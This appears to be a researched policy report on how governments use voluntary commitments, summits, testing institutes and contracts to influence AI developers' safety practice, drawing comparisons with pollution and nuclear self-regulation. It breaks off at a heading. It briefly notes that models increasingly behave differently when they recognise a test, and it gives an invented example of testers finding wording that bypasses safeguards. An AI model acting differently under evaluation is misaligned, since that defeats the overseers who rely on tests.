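# How governments influence AI developers' safety practice without new money or binding rules

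## What soft levers are and how to judge whether they worked

Governments can try to change how companies build, test and release artificial intelligence without passing a law or setting up a new spending programme. They can ask for a public promise, host a summit, offer to test a model or write conditions into a contract. These are soft levers, which a company can decline without breaking any new rule. The main targets have been the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies are called frontier developers, or labs.

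The European Union, California and South Korea have put some AI safety practices into law, but most of the industry's risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than a hundred experts. The review also found a gap in the evidence on how far developers keep their voluntary promises. It is even harder to tell whether a developer that kept a promise would have done the same without making it.

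### The safety practices at stake

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They use fixed sets of questions and tasks, as well as red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for ways to make the model misbehave. Passing these tests is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that red teams with little time or access miss flaws, and that models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test.

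A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien's commentary on promises that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, describes weights as the core intellectual property behind AI systems. Theft by insiders was one worry behind those promises, and senior US officials had warned of theft by foreign states.

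Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who abuse it. Some developers also let outsiders test their models, and most publish results in a model card or system card, a document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Developers also decide whether and how to release a model. They can hold it back, offer it to a few users first, sell access through an online service they control, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

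Many developers tie these practices together in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer adds stated security measures and monitoring. The frameworks differ a good deal in how far they bind the company, and not all say when it would halt a release or development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them in 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development.

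### The six levers

Governments have used six soft levers on these practices.

- A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a developer makes to a government, with no penalty of its own if the developer breaks it.
- A convening is a meeting at which governments bring developers and other states together to agree on declarations or promises; the main series, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts among the soft instruments of international AI policy, ran from Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023) through Seoul and Paris to New Delhi (February 2026).
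- An evaluation institute is a government body that tests AI models, often before release and by agreement with the developer, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- A technical standard is a shared written specification for a product or process, which an industry-led body usually drafts and which a government can support with staff, research or endorsement.
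- A safe harbor is a rule that protects a person or company from a legal claim or penalty if they meet stated conditions.
- Procurement terms are the conditions that a government writes into its contracts when it buys a product.

Officials can also make informal requests, which carry more weight when the official has power over the company in some other matter, such as export licences or mergers. This informal pressure can accompany any of the six.

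The phrase "without new money or binding rules" applies only loosely to the six levers, since some involve spending or legislation. An evaluation institute has to cover salaries and computing bills. A government that buys AI software spends money, though from existing budgets. Creating a safe harbor often takes a statute. But none of the six requires a developer to change its practice. A company can turn down a test, decline to bid for a contract, or ignore a safe harbor and keep its existing legal exposure. The EU's AI Act is outside this category because it imposes duties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a borderline case, since companies choose whether to sign it but do so to show that they comply with the Act.

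In his 1983 book *The Tools of Government*, Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, divided everything a government can use into four groups (Page and McLean, 2025, *Christopher Cropper Hood*). Nodality is a government's place at the centre of information networks, which lets it give out and collect information. Authority is the power to demand, forbid or guarantee. Treasure is money, and organisation is the people, buildings and equipment under the government's direct control. Margetts (2015), who wrote a later version of the scheme with Hood, called nodality the cheapest of the four and the least burdensome to citizens.

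Voluntary commitments and convenings rely mostly on nodality, procurement terms on treasure, and an evaluation institute on organisation. A safe harbor uses authority to guarantee something rather than forbid it. Standards rely on both nodality and organisation, because a government that wants to shape a standard has to send people who know the subject. Hood also separated "effectors", tools that act on the world, from "detectors", tools a government uses to find out what is going on. An evaluation institute is both, because its testers learn what a model can do, and what they tell the developer may lead it to fix a problem. Hood thought the scheme had limited practical use beyond making sense of complexity. It lists the resources a government has but doesn't explain why a company would respond to them.

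### Why a company would respond

Reputation is the most familiar reason for a developer to comply. It may want customers, staff and legislators to think it responsible, and may fear the embarrassment of a broken promise. But reputation works only where somebody can see what the company does next. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, warn that a public pledge can create the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. The company then gets the reputational benefit just by signing.

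A government can also give a developer information it lacks. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers, and weapons laboratories know things about pathogens, that a software company cannot easily learn. Ee and O'Brien report that by 2023 the US government had already briefed leading labs on cybersecurity threats. If government testers show a developer a hole in its safeguards, the developer may close it without being threatened. Sharing information helps with problems the developer already wants to solve, but does little where safety conflicts with profit.

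Governments can use access to customers as a lever through their own purchases and, less directly, through standards. Buyers often cannot judge the quality of a complicated product. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) explains that a standard shows that the product meets a known level, which narrows the gap between what the seller and the buyer know. A developer that wants those buyers then has a commercial reason to meet the standard.

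A safe harbor motivates companies by lowering their legal risk, and other levers can have a similar effect. Rival companies that share safety information may worry that competition authorities will treat the exchange as collusion. Ee and O'Brien suggested that the White House's 2023 endorsement of such sharing might ease that worry, even though it changed no law.

The remaining reason is fear of something harsher.

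### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call this fear the "shadow of hierarchy". Hierarchy here means the decisions of legislatures and executives, and the shadow is the prospect of such a decision while companies negotiate or regulate themselves. In its strong form, the idea is that voluntary cooperation depends on a credible threat of law. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, stress that companies respond to how likely legislators are to carry out the threat and to the form the law would take.

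Some invented figures make the logic plain. Suppose that keeping a voluntary promise costs a company $10 million and that a law on the same subject would cost it $100 million. If cooperation by the company lowers the chance of the law from 30% to 10%, it saves the company $20 million on average, and the promise is worth keeping. In general, with c for the cost of the promise, L for the cost of the law, and p₀ and p₁ for the chance of the law without and with cooperation, fear alone is enough when

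c < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

If the legislature is deadlocked and the chance of a law is 2% whether or not the company acts, the right-hand side is zero and fear of a law gives the company no reason to act. The formula also shows why companies free-ride. One company's good conduct may barely lower the probability, and any reduction benefits every company in the industry, including those that did nothing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* identifies a similar problem with AI safety measures, which is that one developer's protections achieve less if its competitors do not adopt comparable ones.

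Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe how the prospect of legislation pushed European plastics and paper manufacturers to regulate themselves, and how a disagreement between two departments of the European Commission over whether to legislate made the threat less believable. The results in plastics were poor because no one in government supervised the industry after it agreed to act. A threat of legislation may therefore be enough to get companies to promise action but not enough to make them follow through.

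A credible threat can also backfire. Meyer studied an attempt to design a common freight container for European road, rail and water transport. An industry committee had reached a preliminary agreement by 1997. In 2003 the Commission hinted that it would legislate if the industry did not settle on one standard. Companies believed the threat, and the industry's own process then began to fail. Meyer argues that the threat exposed a technical negotiation to political dispute. One case doesn't overturn the general idea, but it is a good reason not to assume that a threat caused the cooperation that took place near it.

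### Telling influence from coincidence

Judging whether a lever worked requires knowing what the developer would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. Comparing the developer's practice before and after is a poor substitute, because AI developers were changing quickly for other reasons, including competition, customer demands and more capable models.

Comparing companies that took part with companies that stayed out has a different problem, the selection effect. Companies choose whether to sign, and those that already do what a promise requires have the least to lose by signing. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises to the White House. Early signatories tended to score higher, and the top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Joining early may have changed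 these companies, or companies with large safety teams may have been more likely to join early. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations because they measure what each company disclosed, not what it would have done if it had not signed.

A three-part scale helps separate such cases. An attributed change is a change in practice that evidence ties to the lever, such as a repair that a developer made after a government test. A coincident change followed the lever but might have happened without it. A symbolic response is a signature, statement or document with no observable change in practice behind it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes something close to this as "decoupling", a term from the sociology of organisations for when an organisation separates the structure it displays from the work it does. A response that looks symbolic from outside may not be, because a company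 may have good security reasons not to describe how it guards its weights.

We can place a case on the scale by asking five questions. The first is whether the practice already existed. If it did, a promise to continue it adds nothing unless the company was about to stop. The second is whether companies that took no part also changed. If they did, something other than the lever probably caused the change in both groups, although a lever can also affect companies that never signed by changing expectations across the industry.

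A company will take an easy step for the publicity alone, so a delayed launch or a lost sale is stronger evidence that something pushed it to change. It also matters whether the change lasted. Zhu traced 710 commitments across successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, so reading only the first versions would give too generous a view of what developers had promised.

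It is hard for outsiders to check how developers have changed their frameworks or whether they follow them. On Zhu's strict measure, the developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of the material changes. The figure was 30% on a lenient measure that counts a vague mention as disclosure. There are also no standardised outside audits of whether developers follow their frameworks.

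In an invented example, a government asks five developers to promise that outsiders will test each new model before release to see whether it can help people develop biological weapons. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm sign, but Dogwood refuses.

Alder has hired outside testers for two years and continues to do so. Its testing is real, but its signature is a symbolic response because its practice did not change. Birch and Dogwood both start outside testing three months later, after a large hospital chain tells them it will not buy untested models, so Birch's change is coincident. Elm publishes a page about its commitment to safety but shows no sign of having tested anything, so its response is also symbolic.

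Cedar gives its model to the government's evaluation institute. The testers find a wording that gets past the safeguards and produces instructions for growing a pathogen. Cedar postpones its launch by three weeks and repairs the fault, and the institute confirms the repair in a second test. The repair is an attributed change because Cedar did not know of the fault, the delay cost it money, and a dated record links the test to the repair. If Cedar drops outside testing the following year, the repair still counts, but it would be wrong to claim that the promise made testing a regular practice. Someone counting kept promises would credit the government with three of the four signatories, but the evidence supports crediting it with only one repair.

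## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Economists have studied voluntary pollution programmes far more thoroughly than anyone has studied voluntary AI commitments. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required manufacturers to report each year on the toxic chemicals they release, so researchers can compare the reported releases of companies that joined a voluntary programme with those of companies that did not.

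### Responsible Care

In the 1980s the American chemical industry had a reputation problem. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the industry's own polls showed most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members made the same kind of promise that governments now ask of AI developers, although no government ran the programme.

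The programme's codes listed over 100 management practices but set no emission levels. Each company chose its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. By 2000 the association had not expelled any company for failing to meet the requirements.

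King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

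Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members did. The effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between firms. However, that estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up improvement.

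The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same decade. Improvement sped up after Responsible Care launched, but only among non-members; members improved no faster than before. Comparing only the industry's total emissions before and after 1989 would have hidden this difference and made the programme look successful. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention onto the companies outside it.

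A programme may look worse than it is because dirty firms join to get help, or better than it is because firms that were about to clean up anyway join for the credit. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove both distortions with instrumental variables, which are factors that change a firm's chance of joining but have no direct effect on the pollution being measured. Their earlier working paper uses the chemical company Dow as an example. Local pressure at a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, but would not by itself reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions change with membership, the programme is a plausible cause. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads from one plant to the other, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for that.

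Their published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Plants owned by Responsible Care members had toxicity-weighted pollution 15.9% higher than at statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The working paper, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no reduction on average and an increase of 7–9% only in some versions of the analysis.

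### The 33/50 programme

The EPA's 33/50 programme is closer to what governments have done with AI developers, because a public agency asked companies for a promise. In 1991 the EPA began writing to chief executives asking for cuts in 17 high-priority chemicals. The national goal was a 33% reduction from 1988 levels by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. The EPA offered them publicity, certificates and a chance to exchange technical information. It set no targets for individual companies and no penalties for refusing or dropping out. It also stated that participation was "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008), so joining would not win a company any relief from normal inspections.

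According to the EPA, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But reductions were measured from 1988 and the first letters went out in 1991, so the total included three years of reductions made before any company had promised anything.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, estimated that the programme significantly reduced the chemical industry's toxic releases between 1991 and 1993, after correcting statistically for the fact that participants had chosen to join. Vidovic and Khanna (2007; a different Khanna), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at firms in 19 industry groups up to 1995 and concluded instead that the fall in releases came from a trend independent of the programme.

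A voluntary programme can appear to cause reductions that would have happened anyway. For example, two groups of factories might each release 100 tonnes of pollution a year. The owners of one group have already ordered equipment that will cut their releases to 60 tonnes, and they sign the EPA's letter because it requires nothing more of them. The other owners have ordered less equipment, which will cut their releases to 80 tonnes, and don't sign. A researcher who later compared the groups would attribute the 20-tonne difference to the programme, even though it had no effect. The researcher can correct for this only as far as the statistical model captures why the first group signed, and an equipment order placed before the letter arrived is hard to detect in emissions data.

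Vidovic and Khanna later made a narrower comparison in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011), which covers 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had all joined the programme. The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its facilities took part, and some facilities submitted their own commitments. Facilities that made their own commitment did not reduce the target chemicals any more than those that made none. This design handles differences between companies well, but it would miss the programme's effect if a chief executive responded by ordering cuts at every facility.

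*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) found that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants, though the effect was weaker with company-level participation data. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a literature in which both sides argue with equal conviction. Economists could not agree on whether the programme worked, even though they had compulsory data on thousands of factories, a clear target and a published baseline. Counting how many AI commitments were kept is unlikely to give a firmer answer about whether those commitments work.

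All these comparisons can also miss a programme's effect on non-members. If companies cut pollution because they fear a new law, members and non-members will both improve, since the law would cover both. The programme then appears to have no effect, even if the government made the threat known by announcing the programme.

Evaluations of 33/50 had mixed results, and neither study of Responsible Care found that it made members cleaner. A 2007 review of case studies, published in *Resources*, did not rule out voluntary efforts, but it found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvement and advised against relying on them where a government wants a major change in behaviour.

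### Inspection, threats and certification

A programme with a poor average result can still include companies that keep their word. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which ones do. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to test whether those that had committed to police themselves went on to comply better with the law.

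Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Close inspection makes it hard to neglect a promise unnoticed, and inspecting competitors reassures a company that its rivals are not saving money by cheating. An explicit threat brings in companies that want the threat to go away, and signing may be enough to achieve that. Short and Toffel attribute the difference to motivation, because a company that commits without being threatened is more likely to believe in what it is doing.

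Short and Toffel's results complicate the idea of the shadow of hierarchy. Fear of a law can produce promises, as in the European plastics case, but routine inspection seems to do more to get them kept. Facilities with poor compliance records, which a government would most like to change, were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

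Independent auditors can inspect companies in place of the state. They certify sites that meet ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which draws on thousands of American manufacturing facilities, reports that the standard attracted sites that were already cleaner than average and that adopting it made them cleaner still. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, attracted dirtier firms and had no outside check in the years that King and Lenox studied. Audits seem to deter companies that want the credit for joining a programme without doing what it requires. The chemical industry eventually accepted the need for them, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates mandatory independent certification for all Responsible Care participants to 2005.

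### The nuclear operators' institute

The favourable case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979. At a meeting transcribed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, INPO's representatives said that many in the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" before the accident, but within weeks of it saw that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety.

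Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect other operators' plants against shared performance criteria. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* notes that the industry gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change. Ho Nieh, chair of the NRC, told E&E News in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

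It helps that leaving INPO would be very costly. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC and admires INPO, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney also argues that Three Mile Island made plant owners realise that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, had made them one another's insurers. That gives each owner a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors.

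A regulator that can close a plant backs up the peer pressure. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a member to the NRC, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase from Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although it had access to them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

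It is uncertain how much of American nuclear safety is due to INPO. Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and many in the industry agree. INPO has a better reputation than Responsible Care, but there is much less statistical evidence about its effects. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the NRC was active throughout, which makes INPO's effect hard to isolate. Major accidents are also so rare that their absence is weak evidence.

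### Which conditions hold for AI developers

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists what effective programmes share: pressure from campaign groups or a threat of regulation, clear and impartial evaluation, and a forum in which members can negotiate new rules. In a joint paper, King and Lenox call for "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge a company and can penalise it for failing. Judging by INPO's history, it also helps if a programme has few members, they compete little with each other, and they share a financial stake in each other's accidents.

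Frontier developers are few enough to meet the condition on numbers, and each can follow what the others publish. They also share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to legislation affecting all of them. The chemical industry was also motivated by a shared reputation, but King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by working on public perception without fixing the underlying problem.

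The nuclear comparison fails on competition. Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a plant in the next state. An AI developer that delays a model for a month may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. AI developers also don't insure one another as reactor owners do, so they stand to gain as much as they lose from a competitor's carelessness.

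Outsiders know less about AI than about chemicals. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's weaknesses because the law required factories to report their emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers have no equivalent inventory of dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. Most of what outsiders know comes from documents that the companies write under their own safety frameworks, with thresholds they also set. Responsible Care worked in much the same way before certification. Government evaluation institutes could supply the missing expertise, but where they test by agreement, a developer can refuse, which a reactor owner cannot do with the NRC.

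An industry body could try to fill the gap, but American competition law often restricts the penalties that a trade association can impose, which is one reason the chemical association was so lenient with its members. The body would also have to keep up with developers who replace their models within months, whereas INPO built its criteria around reactors that run for decades. Several nuclear startups are balking at joining even INPO, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest of the E&E article.

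The small number of developers also makes their promises harder to evaluate. When nearly every leading company signs the same commitment within a few months, almost no similar company is left to compare the signatories with. INPO's effect is hard to measure for the same reason.

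## Voluntary commitments and whether developers kept them

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024 after launching its own AI product. The commitments were the first major promises leading AI developers made to a government.

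### The eight White House commitments

The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts red-team new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias
2. share information with governments and each other about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards
3. guard unreleased model weights against theft, including theft by insiders
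4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. develop watermarks or similar markers for AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, including the safety tests they ran
7. research the risks that AI poses to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about the technology.

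The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, and it named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the released models. Read literally, it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. In September the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

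The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies did what they had promised.

### What sixteen companies could show

Two years later, Wang and colleagues checked whether the companies had kept their commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection met this indicator, which required a company to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

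The team counted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements.

The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The first seven companies, which signed in July 2023, averaged 69%, although one of them, Inflection, scored only 37%. Those that signed that September averaged 45%. Scores varied even more between commitments.

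| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar markers | 92% | Companies with no audio or image models got the points by default; the eight that make such models averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Twelve showed that they do AI safety research |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 joined a government-run consortium; two had agreements to share non-public information with the US government |
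| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven showed internal red-teaming and eight external; two covered every listed risk |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The average score for protecting model weights depends on how Palantir is scored. The paper's tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%, but its text gives Palantir zero. Either way, the average is the lowest of the eight commitments. Some of the zeros went to companies that largely do not develop models, so the White House's request that they protect weights was poorly suited to them. Meta and Nvidia do develop models, and they also scored zero.

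The scores can be too low because they cover only what companies disclosed. Only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

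Even a complete record of what the companies did would not show what the promise changed. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and did not score any company that hadn't made the promise. Their automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for a step it took in February, before it made the promise in July. Companies also had other motives. A business has to describe what its product can do to sell it, so the perfect record on reporting capabilities is weak evidence that the promise had any influence.

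The companies' own accounts don't settle whether they kept their commitments either. Meta counted its public releases about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies, but Wang and colleagues rejected this because anyone could already read them. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security bugs, but did not specify that these covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after signing, signatories publish what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of the commitment.

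### The Seoul commitments

The next large set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was more specific. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to them at a summit in Seoul. The total rose to twenty when 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The signatories include companies from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

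The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) restates all eight White House commitments as current best practice and adds a new one. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company has to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without protective measures, and explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no measures could keep the risks below the thresholds.

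That is a much stronger promise than anything on the White House list, but it has two weaknesses. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", so it can set them high enough that it never has to stop. The text also allows companies' approaches to all eight of its paragraphs to "evolve in the future", provided they explain the change publicly. The promise not to proceed is in one of those paragraphs, so under a literal reading a company could drop it and stay within the agreement by publicly explaining why.

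### How many frameworks the pledge produced

The promise to publish a framework is easier to check than most, because it had a deadline and called for a public document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025, all of them Seoul signatories. That is 60% of the twenty signatories, or less if late frameworks count as broken promises.

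The pledge cannot take credit for all twelve. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe twelve companies as having published frameworks following the Seoul summit. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The upper limit on the number of companies that the pledge led to publish a first framework is therefore

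12 − 3 = 9.

Put another way, seventeen signatories had something new to do, and nine of them did it.

The true number could be lower than nine because companies had other reasons to publish. One was imitation. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, before any government had collected the Seoul promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that he asks people who join because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in that account, but competition for staff is a plausible cause unrelated to any summit. Another reason was law, since the European Union and California were both moving towards requiring frameworks during 2025.

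There is also evidence that the pledge had an effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of at least twelve frameworks to 2025, the year of the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs earlier, so if the report's twelve are the ones on METR's list, at least seven of the nine new ones appeared that year. METR also listed no framework from a company that had not signed, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because few leading developers outside China had stayed out. A company could also have written its framework shortly before Seoul because it knew what governments would ask for, in which case nine would be slightly too low a count of the frameworks the pledge could have caused. The pledge probably caused several of the nine, but nobody can say which.

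The Seoul text calls for frameworks to include risk thresholds, a promise to halt development and a promise to halt deployment. METR recorded which companies had each element, and only six had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but not development, Magic and Nvidia did the reverse, and Cohere set neither. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge can account for at most three new frameworks with the main elements it asked for.

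The other eight signatories did less. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no framework from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) concludes that all eight, including the three Chinese signatories, failed to honour the commitment, but notes that the problem was not specific to China.

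METR's count of twelve developers with published safety frameworks appears to be the latest full count as of late 2026. A higher count now would be weak evidence of the Seoul pledge's effect, because laws in California, New York and the EU have begun to require frameworks from frontier developers. If Mistral published one now, the EU's rules would be a more likely cause than the pledge, whose February 2025 deadline it missed.

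Having a framework does not guarantee good safety practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade developers, gave failing grades to three companies. xAI had a framework; Mistral had signed at Seoul but, by METR's count, had not published one; and DeepSeek was not a signatory. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, gave them low marks, and found much of the wording too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

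### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

A dispute over one of Google's models shows how vague wording can protect a company. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" and said that it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google didn't publish a model card until three weeks later, and one AI governance expert called the six-page card "meager". A longer report appeared in late June.

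In August sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The lawmakers also complained that the card gave no substantive detail about outside testing and that Google had refused to confirm whether UK AISI had taken part.

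Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said that UK AISI and other outside organisations test its models for safety, including Gemini 2.5. Google did not mention that UK AISI got access to Gemini 2.5 only after its release, too late for the findings to affect the decision to release it.

Whether Google broke a promise depends on how strictly one reads the Seoul text. The signatories agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities", but the text sets a deadline only for the safety framework, which Google DeepMind had already published. Google had also said in May that a fuller report would come with the final version of the model. If "deployment" means when the public can first use a model, the short card was three weeks late and the full report about three months late. Google has a reasonable defence if a preview does not count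 as deployment.

Google's defence on outside testing is only partly convincing. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, but to consider the results of outside tests only "as appropriate", so giving UK AISI access after release does not clearly break the agreement. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google's refusal to say whether UK AISI had tested the model is hard to reconcile with this promise, although it has no deadline either.

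The lawmakers seem to have understood that gaps in the text let both sides claim to be right. They asked Google to fill those gaps by defining deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, publishing safety reports on a set timetable, and naming its outside testers and the dates of their tests.

Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, so a developer can avoid the reporting promise by deciding that a product falls outside the definition.

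Google's public commitment did not get the model card published on time, but it did give critics a promise to hold the company to. Without it, the lawmakers could have called the late card bad practice but not a breach of trust.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

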